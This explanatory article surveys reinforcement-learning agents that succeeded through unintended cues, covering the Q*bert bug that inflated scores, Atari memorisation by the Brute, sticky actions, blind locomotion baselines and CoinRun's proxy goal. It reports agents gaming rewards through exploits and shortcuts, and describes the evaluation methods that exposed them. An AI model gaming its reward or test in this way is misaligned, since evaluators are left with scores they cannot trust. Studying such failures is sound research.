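# Reinforcement learning successes that rested on unintended cues, and the evidence that exposed them

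## What it means for an agent to succeed for the wrong reason

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated house, or a set of mathematics problems. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current picture on a game screen, and picks an action, such as pressing the jump button. The environment changes in response and returns a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy over thousands or millions of attempts so that it collects more reward.

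An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return as G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a policy that reaches it sooner gets a slightly higher return. The best policy has the highest expected return.

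The designers' intended goal (win the match, reach the room, solve the problem) enters that formula only through the reward they chose. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

### Where a benchmark score comes from

A benchmark score is normally the trained agent's mean return over many episodes, or the share of those episodes that end in success. The choice of episodes matters a good deal. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the most common benchmarks customarily used the same environments for training and testing. An agent can do well on such a test by memorising the environments it trained on.

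Their remedy was procedural generation, in which a program builds each game level from a random seed, so it can supply any number of new ones. Levels from the same generator that the agent never saw in training are called held-out levels. Cobbe and colleagues built a platform game called CoinRun this way and trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an unlimited supply. They averaged each agent's final performance over 10,000 episodes and repeated the whole experiment five times. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on held-out levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

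Held-out levels catch memorisation, but they come from the same distribution as the training levels, so they share any regularity that the generator builds into every level. In CoinRun, for example, the coin always lay at the far right. An agent that relies on such a regularity will pass the held-out test as easily as it passed training.

### Cues, shortcuts, exploits and proxy goals

This is called shortcut learning, a term from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper illustrates it with an anecdote about rats that appeared to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and their apparent skill with colour disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

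The same researchers then reproduced the effect with a small neural network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more pictures of the same sort could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

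A cue is any feature of the input or the environment that the agent's behaviour depends on. An agent that heads for a coin because it sees the coin is using an intended cue. A shortcut is a way of scoring well that relies on an unintended cue or a flaw, and that fails without it. If the flaw is in the game, the simulator or the scoring code, the shortcut is an exploit.

A proxy goal coincides with the intended goal during training but can diverge from it later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the two goals diverge. An agent in a new situation may act incompetently, which is a failure of capability. Or it may still act skilfully but get low reward because it appears to pursue a different goal, which is goal misgeneralization. Researchers infer a proxy goal from behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues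 concede that more than one goal may fit what their agents did.

These definitions cover three situations that call for different remedies.

In one kind of case, the agent earns its reward as the designers intended, but it follows the wrong cue. It returns the ball over the net or reaches the end of the level, and the score records this accurately. The problem appears only when the cue and the goal no longer coincide.

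In another category, a fault in the game, simulator or scorer inflates the score. The score is then misleading even on the episodes that produced it, without any change to the environment. The boundary of this category is a bit unclear. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. It would be fairer to call this an oversight by the designers than a bug, though one could call it either. The broader term, reward hacking, covers both faulty code and badly chosen rewards.

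Finally, the gain may come from answers the system already had. Geirhos and colleagues describe a history student who learns a chapter by rote and outscores a classmate who understands it, because the exam has multiple-choice questions such as how many elephants Hannibal had. The student's answers are correct and are marked correctly. The equivalent for a language model is contamination, where the benchmark's questions or answers were in the model's training data.

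### Why the score cannot settle the matter

Take two policies of equal skill. Both jump and dodge equally well, but one steers by the intended goal and the other by a cue. On any level where cue and goal coincide, they behave alike and earn the same return. Scale the returns so that each level pays between 0 and 1, and let p be the fraction of test levels on which cue and goal coincide. Write a for the average return that both policies earn on those levels, and b and b′ for what the intended policy and the shortcut policy earn on the rest. Then:

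- intended policy's score = p·a + (1 − p)·b
- shortcut policy's score = p·a + (1 − p)·b′

The first term cancels when one subtracts the scores, which leaves (1 − p)(b − b′). Since b and b′ both lie between 0 and 1, the scores can differ by at most 1 − p. And a random sample of N levels contains, on average, N(1 − p) that can tell the policies apart at all. For a test of 1,000 levels:

| Fraction p where cue and goal coincide | Levels that can tell the policies apart, on average | Largest possible difference in score |
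|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 |

At p = 1, no test level is informative, so making the test larger doesn't help.

In the middle row, the evaluation contains evidence of the shortcut, but the average score hides it. Suppose that both policies succeed on 90% of the levels where cue and goal coincide, and that on the others the intended policy still succeeds 90% of the time while the shortcut policy always fails. Their expected scores are 0.90 and 0.882. If each policy plays its own random sample of 1,000 levels, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.014 from sampling alone, so a gap of 0.018 is barely larger than the noise. Real experiments are noisier still, because results also vary between training runs. The difference is overwhelming on the 20 levels where cue and goal disagree, since the intended policy solves about 18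 of them and the shortcut policy solves none. But only someone who already suspected the cue would know to examine those levels separately.

At p = 0.5 the gap is obvious, but the score alone isn't enough to identify its cause. The skilled shortcut policy from the last paragraph would score 0.45, and so would a less skilled policy that pursues the right goal and succeeds on 45% of all levels. The argument depends on the policies being equally skilled, and in practice nobody knows their skill in advance. The bound is also only an upper limit, because a policy that ignores the goal will sometimes reach it by accident.

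The same arithmetic explains why a shortcut can survive training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal ("go to the corner") is also optimal for the true one ("go to the cheese"). Training on such a level does not favor the true goal over the proxy. Let α (corresponding to 1 − p) be the share of training levels that do distinguish the two goals, and let ε be the shortfall from the best possible average return at which training may stop. The paper's first theorem, with returns again between 0 and 1, is that if α is no larger than ε, then some policy counts as good enough in training but still pursues the corner perfectly, at the expense of the cheese,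 once the cheese moves. For example, if 2% of training levels distinguish the goals, training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average return may produce a policy that has not learned to seek the cheese.

This theorem establishes only what is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly leave out the question of whether training will find the bad policy rather than the good one. Langosco and colleagues give a reason to worry that it will, which is that proxies tend to be easier to learn than the real goal, either because they use simpler features or because they bring reward more often along the way. In machine learning more widely, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models that share a specification and training data and reach equivalent held-out performance, but differ substantially in a new setting because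 of arbitrary choices made in training.

Reinforcement learning adds a complication because the agent partly creates its own data. *Bad Habits* (2023) uses the term "policy confounding" for cases in which a policy, by influencing what the agent later observes, produces correlations that the task does not guarantee. An agent that always takes the same route sees only what lies along it, and a feature that happens to accompany reward there becomes a dependable cue. *Breaking Habits* (2025) stresses that a different path through the same environment is then enough to cause the failure. So p can be close to 1 over the episodes the agent generates, even where the environment contains many situations that would expose the cue.

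### Evidence that goes beyond the score

The simplest check is to watch episodes. An average return doesn't show what the agent did to get it, but a few minutes of video may show the agent doing something absurd. Watching works best for catching exploits and is much less useful for detecting reliance on a wrong cue, because the behaviour looks perfect as long as the cue and the goal coincide.

Finding out which cue an agent relies on requires an intervention test, which changes one feature of the environment, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the behaviour follows that feature. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes such a test for robots that take spoken or written instructions. During training, an irrelevant visual cue accompanies each instruction. An ordinary test keeps the same pairings, but the intervention test crosses them, so that the instruction calls for one task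 and the cue points to another. The paper measures how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. This is better than counting failures, since a robot may fail for many reasons.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an intervention test on a language model that they had trained by reinforcement learning to use web search and a Python interpreter. The training set held 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and every factual question began with a tag resembling a web-index label. The tag carried no information about whether a search was necessary. They then gave the model school mathematics problems, each once with the tag and once without. It searched the web on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the untagged ones. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so grading only the final answers would have revealed almost nothing.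 A different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, coincided with a much larger drop in accuracy, from 93.4% to 81.6%. Because the researchers planted these cues themselves, the test gives clear causal evidence but doesn't show how often such habits form in ordinary training.

Input ablation changes what the agent perceives rather than the world itself. The researcher hides part of the input, or shows only that part, to learn whether the agent needs it. The extreme case is a blind baseline, the score of a policy that cannot perceive the thing that is supposed to matter. Geirhos and colleagues cite models that answered questions about a film without receiving the film. A high blind baseline shows that the test can be passed without the ability in question, but not that any particular agent with the full input passed it that way.

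A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output. It can suggest which cue the agent relies on, and an intervention can then test whether it does.

If the scorer may be faulty, or the model may have known the answers in advance, a useful check is to compare the result with an independent measurement. For example, researchers could time a program with a second clock, or test the model on questions written after its training data were collected.

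## Q*bert: a score inflated by a bug in the game

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is a benchmark of more than 60 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. It runs the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware. The agent receives the screen image and chooses a joystick movement, and its reward is the points it scores. Researchers use the benchmark heavily because video games require a wide set of skills, such as perception, exploration and control (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*).

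In Q\*bert, the player hops diagonally from cube to cube on a pyramid. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the level is complete once every cube has the target colour. The player starts with three lives and loses one by touching a purple enemy. The most persistent enemy is a snake called Coily, who chases the player around the pyramid. Pixelated Arcade's *Q\*bert* lists 500 points for luring Coily over the edge and 25 for turning a cube its final colour.

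### Training by perturbing the weights

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on Q\*bert and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a type of algorithm that dates from the 1970s. Their policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million weights. Each round of training had four steps:

1. Make 798 copies of the network and add different random noise to the weights of each.
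2. Let every copy play one episode and record its score.
3. Rank the copies by score and select the best 50.
4. Move the original weights towards those 50, with the most influence for the highest-ranked copy.

In symbols, the new weights are θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀), where θ is the old weights, σ sets the size of the noise, and εⱼ is the noise added to the copy ranked jth. The influence wⱼ is proportional to log(50.5) − log(j), so the best copy gets about 8% of the total influence and the fiftieth about 0.02%.

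The algorithm is a black-box policy search, applied here to a reinforcement learning benchmark. It uses only the total score of each episode, whereas gradient-based reinforcement learning uses the agent's individual actions and rewards to adjust the weights. Both methods reinforce whatever behaviour scores points, so both could in principle learn to exploit a bug. But they explore differently, and the Q\*bert result doesn't show that a gradient-based method would have found the same bug.

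Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three policies per game, each for ten hours on 400 processors. They label this "5 hours" because 800 processors would have needed half the time. They then tested each final policy on 30 episodes. Each episode began with a random delay of up to 30 steps and could last at most 25,000 decisions, or 100,000 frames, which is about 28 minutes of play.

### Two ways to avoid finishing the level

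The researchers found two odd strategies in Q\*bert. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until Coily, an enemy, is right beside it, then jumps off the pyramid. Coily jumps after it and dies, and the agent collects the points and repeats the cycle.

Accounts differ on why this doesn't end the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points for an extra one. Lehman, Clune and colleagues wrote in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that the game fails to count the jump as a lost life, and that the bug was already known. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote this second account, and it agrees with the hobbyist reference site Atari Compendium. The site lists a bug that lets a player jump off the right side of the top of the pyramid without losing a life if Coily is close behind,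 and describes the agent's trick as a similar one on the left side. The second account seems more likely, which would make the strategy an exploit of faulty code rather than a loophole in the scoring rules, as the first account implies.

The other strategy is clearly an exploit. The agent completes the first level and then keeps hopping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game should then advance to the second level, but instead the cubes start to blink and the score climbs to nearly a million before time runs out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best score by a learning algorithm was around 24,000, and the game's counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times. The agent seems to keep gaining points until the episode ends, so the final score depends largely on the time limit.

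### What the score table showed

For comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained three policies with a more specialised evolution strategy from OpenAI. These were the scores on Q\*bert after the longer training period, as a mean over 30 episodes with the standard deviation:

| Training run | Basic evolution strategy | OpenAI's evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
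| Middle | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Worst | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

A standard deviation of zero means that the policy got the same score in all 30 episodes, which is possible because the emulator is deterministic. In the top left entry, the standard deviation is much larger than the mean. Since Q\*bert scores can't be negative, this indicates that a few enormous scores are pulling up the average.

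The researchers reported that the policy failed to trigger the bug reliably, and that 22 of its 30 episodes ended with a low score. If those 22 episodes all had the same score and the other eight shared a higher one, the published mean and standard deviation imply a low score of a few thousand and a high score of 970,000 to 980,000. The average of 263,242 is therefore far from the score of either kind of episode. A typical episode probably scored less than the middle run's 16,673 points, even though the table ranks the middle run far below this one.

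Averaging the three training runs would have hidden still more. Their mean is about 95,000 points, seven times the usual human baseline of 13,455 that Toromanoff and colleagues list. A reader who saw only the mean might conclude that the method had mastered Q\*bert.

But the spread shows only that the policy's episodes fell into very different groups, which can happen without a bug. The best Breakout policy in the same paper averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158. Its scores varied because in some episodes the agent made a hole in the side of the wall and bounced the ball through it, a well-known good strategy, and in others it quickly lost. A later agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) scored 238,453 ± 272,387 on Q\*bert. That spread could come from the same bug, a different one, or uneven skill, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

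Chrabaszcz and colleagues discovered the bug by watching their agents play, and they describe it in a section based on that visual inspection. They had not planted the bug or gone looking for it. The video is strong evidence that something is wrong with the game, because it shows the score still rising rapidly after the level is complete, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause.

The ideal test would be to fix the bug and replay the same policy. The 22 low-scoring episodes roughly approximate this, because the network had the same weights and only its starting conditions differed. Judging by those episodes, it seems to have been a mediocre player without the bug.

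### Where the fault lies

The fault could be in the original arcade game, the Atari 2600 version, or the emulator. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game. Davis thought the behaviour didn't look right and doubted that the arcade version would do the same, but he was not familiar with the code of the Atari version, which a different programmer wrote. We therefore can't tell from his comments whether the fault is in the cartridge or the emulator.

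Atari Compendium reports a more direct test, in which hobbyists repeated the agent's moves on a real cartridge and console, and also on Stella, the emulator that ALE builds on. Both times the completed pyramid stayed in play, but a red Coily then appeared and the game moved on to the next round. The site attributes the difference from the agent's result to a slight pause before the first jump after the level ends. If the report is accurate, the bug is in the Atari 2600 cartridge and the emulator reproduces it. The hobbyists did not analyze the code, so the exact cause remains unexplained.

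### Other faults that distort Atari scores

Some faults do seem to come from the emulator, and several make an agent look worse than it is. Toromanoff and colleagues found two by accident when they removed the usual time limit on episodes. BattleZone got stuck consistently, and Yars' Revenge occasionally. Once a game was stuck, even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the game. A single stuck episode could ruin an entire training run, so they ended any episode after five minutes without a reward.

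They also found that in Asterix, the emulator sends a reward of minus one million when the score reaches one million. Their agent's scores rose to a million during training and then dropped to seemingly random values below it. The agent was playing almost perfectly, but its score kept passing a million and falling back to zero. A weaker agent could therefore end up with a higher reported score. Video Pinball and Defender had the same fault. The fault is easy to catch by looking at individual rewards, since none of the 61 games they tested has a legitimate reward below −1,000.

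*First return, then explore* (2020) reports the same rollover in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player searches an underground labyrinth for keys and treasure. Nobody had noticed it there because no earlier agent had come close to a million points. The paper also describes a second bug in ALE's version of the game, which stops a player on the last life from advancing to the next level. This was a serious problem for an agent that had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards faster. The researchers patched the rollover and avoided the second bug by ending each episode at the first death.

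Another reported exploit, in Montezuma's Revenge, looks doubtful. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent using one recorded human game. At first the agent started near the end of the recording and only had to match the human's score from there. As it improved, the researchers moved the starting point back until it could play the entire game. It scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 for the human demonstration.

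The notes accompanying OpenAI's code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), say that the agent learned to exploit "a flaw in the emulator" to make a key reappear. The paper, published in December 2018, describes the same moment in the same video but says the key reappears because enough time has passed, which it calls "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". Both attribute the higher score to extra diamonds that the agent picked up along the way. The later explanation is more specific, and it makes the behaviour a legitimate discovery about the game. The case is therefore poor evidence of an exploit, and it shows how easily researchers can mistake an unfamiliar rule for a bug.

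### Whether using a bug counts as a failure

One could argue that the Q\*bert agent did nothing wrong. Its task was to maximise the score, and no rule required it to complete levels or avoid exploiting bugs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues present the discovery as a success and list it among their paper's contributions. Human players use such tricks too. Atari Compendium explains how to use the older Coily bug to roll over the score counter without leaving the first pyramid.

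Finding bugs is sometimes the goal. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), researchers gave models quests in a game that contained planted bugs and told them to report any problems. A separate model then checked each report against the game's code and the list of planted bugs. An agent that reported Q\*bert's endless level in a test like this would deserve full credit. The Q\*bert agent reported nothing, and someone had to watch it play to learn about the bug. Lehman and colleagues still class the episode as "unintended debugging", and argue that exploits of this kind help researchers by revealing faults that would otherwise stay hidden.

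Whether the exploit is a failure depends on what one concludes from the score. The bug barely affects the main conclusion of Chrabaszcz and colleagues, that a basic evolution strategy can compete with a specialised one. They compared the two methods in 24 pairs of training runs, three for each game. The basic strategy did significantly better in nine pairs and significantly worse in seven, and the inflated Q\*bert run was in only one of the 24. Their test also used the rank order of the scores, so a score of 980,000 counted no more than any other score that beat all its rivals.

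The score is weak evidence that the agent plays Q\*bert well. People who cite Atari scores usually want to know about perception, exploration and control, and an agent that hops around a finished pyramid for most of half an hour demonstrates very little of these. By that standard, the evaluation failed. The comparison with humans is also unreliable. The inflated average is about 20 times the usual human baseline, but Toromanoff and colleagues list a human world record of 2,400,000, more than twice what the agent scored even when the bug worked.

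## Atari scores reached without looking at the screen

The Q\*bert agent chose its moves from the screen image. In the early version of ALE, a program could score well without using the screen, because the emulator was deterministic and the same actions from the same start always produced the same game.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, trace this to the console, which had no source of randomness. Games that needed unpredictability, such as River Raid, computed pseudo-random numbers from a seed stored in the cartridge, often drawing one per frame from the title screen onwards. Enemies moved differently each time because a human never waits exactly as long before starting to play, but a program can start on the same frame every time. According to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*,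 resetting the emulator can also leave different values in its memory and timers, so ALE included code to guarantee a single starting state.

An open-loop policy plays back a fixed sequence of actions instead of reacting to what it observes, as a closed-loop policy does. An open-loop policy can play a deterministic game perfectly, but it would soon go wrong in most real problems.

### The Brute

To find out how far memorisation could go, some of ALE's developers deliberately built an algorithm to exploit the determinism. They called it the Brute. It stores every game it has played in a tree, where each node is a history, meaning the full sequence of actions and screens since the start. It then works as follows:

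1. Play an episode and add its histories and rewards to the tree.
2. Go back through the episode from the last step to the first, and update the value of each action taken.
3. In the next episode, take the action with the highest value at each node, which replays the best game found so far.
4. Occasionally take a random action instead. This usually leads to a history that isn't in the tree yet. No action there has a known value, so the Brute picks at random until the episode ends. If the new total beats the old one, the new path becomes the one to replay.

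In a deterministic game, the update in step 2 is q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b), where r is the reward for taking action a after history h, h′ is the resulting history, and the maximum is over the next actions b. Untried actions count as minus infinity. One sample of each action is enough because repeating it after the same history always gives the same result. The value q(h, a) is therefore the highest total reward the Brute has found from that point on.

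The histories formally include the screens, but the actions already determine the screens, so the screens add no information. The search also stays very narrow. Machado and colleagues give the probability of a random action as 0.005/log(n + 2) at a node visited n times, although another appendix to the same paper has a formula that gives values roughly ten times as large. They justify the narrow search by saying that a single action matters little in most Atari games, as long as the whole sequence serves some purpose.

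Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning agents. DQN (Deep Q-Network) is a neural network that estimates from the screen image how much reward each action will bring. The other agent combined Sarsa, an older algorithm, with hand-designed features describing the relative positions of coloured shapes on the screen. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of play. The table gives average scores over the last 100 training episodes, first in the deterministic emulator and then with "sticky actions", a form of randomness explained below.

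| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, deterministic | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

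In the deterministic emulator, the Brute scored about twice as much as either learning agent in Space Invaders and clearly beat both in Asterix, but it lost in the other three games. The averages in the table include episodes that the Brute spoiled with its own random actions, so they understate the score of its best stored sequence. Machado and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison, from the 2015 extended abstract *The Arcade Learning Environment* by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. That comparison used a different evaluation protocol.

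### What a blind baseline can establish

The Brute doesn't look at the screen, so its results show that a high score in deterministic Asterix or Space Invaders doesn't require perception. DQN might still have learned to track and dodge enemies, even though it scored lower than a good fixed sequence of actions.

A low blind baseline is weak evidence that a game requires looking at the screen. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the Brute averaged about one point because of how it searches. Holding the joystick up throughout, which also requires no perception, would probably have scored much more.

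Some cases fall between memorising and perceiving. A network can receive the screen but use it only to track progress through the game and so select the next memorised action. Later sections describe Sonic agents that may use an on-screen timer this way and a Pong agent that attends to little but its own paddle.

Hausknecht and Stone studied an agent, memorizing-NEAT, that seemed to have memorised its games. An evolutionary algorithm had produced its neural network on deterministic games. A second agent, randomized-NEAT, had evolved on the same games with 0.5% of its actions replaced by random ones. It scored lower in the deterministic emulator but tolerated randomness better. When the researchers tested memorizing-NEAT on 61 games with the same 0.5% of random actions, its performance dropped drastically. This is better evidence about a particular agent than the Brute provides, although a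 network that reacted to the screen in a very brittle way might have failed too.

### Random starts

The first common remedy was to begin each test episode with a random number of no-ops, actions that do nothing. This slightly varies the game's state when the agent takes over, so a single recorded sequence of actions no longer works. But with at most 30 no-ops, there are only 31 possible starts, and the game is deterministic after each one. According to Machado and colleagues, the no-ops have no effect in Freeway.

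No-op starts also leave the agent in full control of its timing, so it can still trigger a bug that requires precisely timed moves. Machado and colleagues name Q\*bert as a game with this risk. Chrabaszcz and colleagues later trained a policy that still seems to have triggered the endless level in some test episodes, despite their random delays.

Hausknecht and Stone had the opposite complaint, finding delays of up to 499 no-ops too harsh because they badly hurt randomized-NEAT as well. Both complaints can be right, because an unfamiliar start can ruin a decent policy that was never trained from it but barely affect a memorising policy that was trained from every start. Randomized-NEAT had evolved with random actions but, as far as the paper describes, not with random starts.

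*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used human starts, which begin each test episode at a point taken from a recorded human game and so put the agent in much more varied situations. Some scores changed greatly. For DQN in Asterix, *Rainbow* (2017) lists 4,359 from no-op starts, whereas *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists 124.5 from human starts, which is below the 164.5 for random play. The same papers show a much smaller drop in Assault, from 4,280 to 3,332.

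These comparisons are uncertain because the tables may come from different training runs. A later start can also leave fewer points to win. In Pong, for example, an agent that takes over late in the match can't score the full 21. But a shortage of points probably doesn't explain the collapse in Asterix, because Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, scored 17,357 there from no-op starts and 16,837 from human starts. DQN may have memorised its openings, or it may just have coped badly with unfamiliar screens.

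Machado and colleagues say that methods like the Brute still do well under both kinds of random start, but they give no scores. The claim is plausible if the program can train from the starts used in the test. A program that only memorises moves would have nothing to replay from a human start it had not seen before the test.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues therefore proposed adding randomness throughout the episode. With sticky actions, the emulator repeats the previous frame's action with probability 0.25 on each frame, instead of executing the one the agent chose. A new action begins on time with probability 0.75, one frame late with probability 0.19, and two frames late with probability 0.05.

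This severely disrupts a memorised sequence of actions. If the sequence switches between actions 20 times, the chance that every switch happens on exactly the right frame is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A policy that responds to the screen loses much less control. The agents in the table above chose an action every five frames, and the chance that a chosen action has no effect during those frames is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand.

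Replacing some actions with random ones also defeats memorisation, but it harms good policies more than sticky actions do. In Q\*bert, an agent near the edge can lose a life from one random hop. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to doing nothing before it lands on the edge, and the emulator will probably have stopped repeating the hop by the time it lands. Hausknecht and Stone had already found that random repeats hurt memorizing-NEAT as much as random actions did but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT.

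In Machado and colleagues' experiment, sticky actions cut the Brute's score by 62% in Beam Rider and by 87% to 100% in the other four games. DQN's scores changed by −11% to +2%, and Sarsa's fell by 1% to 19%. Machado and colleagues reasonably conclude that only the Brute suffered substantially, but Sarsa's losses were not all noise. In Space Invaders, its average over 24 training runs fell from 723 to 583, a drop more than seven times the standard error of the difference. Sarsa may have relied on determinism a little, or sticky actions may have made the game harder, but we can't tell which from the scores.

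Other researchers found similarly modest effects on learning agents:

- *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software library, reports that sticky actions typically lower the scores of DQN and the stronger Rainbow agent, but that Rainbow still comes out ahead.
- *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) describes agents that learn a model of the game and train within it. In most games, training with sticky actions gave results very similar to the deterministic ones.
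- *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports a slight decrease in mean scores. It attributes this to a component that learns to predict the agent's actions, which sticky actions supply with wrong labels.

However, the test detects only reliance on exact timing, so it can miss agents that ignore the screen. Hausknecht and Stone point out that repeating actions has no effect on a policy that always chooses the same one. A blind policy that tolerates small delays could also pass, as could an agent that looks at the screen but follows the wrong cue. Blanking the screen would test more directly whether an agent needs it.

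Sticky actions with a probability of 0.25 are now the recommended standard. According to ALE's documentation (Farama Foundation, *Environment Specifications*), they have been on by default since version 0.5.0, and 0.25 was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag. Machado and colleagues' protocol also gives the agent all 18 joystick actions in every game and ends a training episode only when the game is over, not at each lost life. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) follows these settings.

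Adoption of sticky actions took time and is still incomplete. In 2020, *First return, then explore* noted that many recent papers still used no-op starts, and tested its own agent with both no-ops and sticky actions. The default setting also varies by software. The Farama Foundation lists a repeat probability of 25% for the "v5" versions of the games but 0% for "v4", and the EnvPool library defaults to 0. If a paper says only that it used "Atari", readers can't tell whether replaying a recorded sequence of actions could have matched its scores.

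### Walking without sensors

Simulated robots provide a useful comparison, because a blind policy there doesn't have to be a fragile recording. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested one on five standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the reward is mainly for moving forward. Each joint follows a wave:

desired position = a·sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

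The amplitude a, phase shift φ and offset b can differ between joints. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, and all joints share these two speeds. An optimiser tunes these few numbers using only the total reward of each episode. The policy receives no observations, so the whole movement can be computed in advance. Some feedback remains because a standard controller uses the measured joint positions to compute the torques, but Raffin and colleagues count that controller as part of the environment.

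They compared the waves with several learning algorithms, including SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), which trains neural networks that receive the full sensor readings. These are mean returns after equal training budgets:

| Task | Open-loop waves | SAC | Waves as a share of SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 4,514 | 27% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 10,538 | 23% |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 4,039 | 31% |
| Swimmer | 356 | 240 | 148% |
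| Walker2d | 1,508 | 3,192 | 47% |

A good score in Swimmer therefore doesn't show whether an agent uses its sensors. SAC did far better than the waves in the other four tasks, but sensing may not account for the entire difference. The waves are a very restricted kind of open-loop policy, and with three times the training budget they reached 2,130 in Ant and 2,500 in Walker2d. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard et al., 2024) presents algorithms that instead learn an arbitrary fixed sequence of actions, and reports strong results on a pendulum and two MuJoCo tasks.

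The wave-based open-loop policy performed poorly when Raffin and colleagues pushed the simulated robots in random directions about 50 times per episode, because it can't detect a push or recover from a fall. Faulty sensors didn't affect it, but SAC's performance deteriorated rapidly with noise in a single sensor. A version of SAC trained with that noise learned to ignore the sensor and still did well, so the ordinary SAC agent had come to depend on an input it didn't need.

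The researchers then moved both policies from a simulator to a real, cat-sized four-legged robot, where only the blind policy could walk. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 to 0.04 metres per second, while the blind wave policy's fell from 0.55 to 0.36. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in a simulation without motor dynamics but not on real motors. Neither policy had trained with randomised simulations, a common precaution that might have helped SAC.

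## CoinRun: running to the end of the level instead of to the coin

Sticky actions disturb the timing of a game but leave its levels unchanged. CoinRun, the platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built at OpenAI, gives the agent new levels to play. The motive, according to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, was that scores on classic benchmarks such as Atari left it unclear whether agents were learning a skill or roughly memorising a route.

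The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are enemies and other obstacles, and hitting one ends the episode. The coin is the only source of reward. At each step the agent receives a 64×64-pixel image centred on its character.

The level generator can draw on about four billion random seeds. For each level it picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. Cobbe and colleagues compared two networks in full. With the better one, agents trained on 100 levels completed 99.4% of those levels but 66.6% of new ones. Agents with an unlimited supply played about two million different levels in training, and they completed 98.1% of training levels and 98.3% of new ones.

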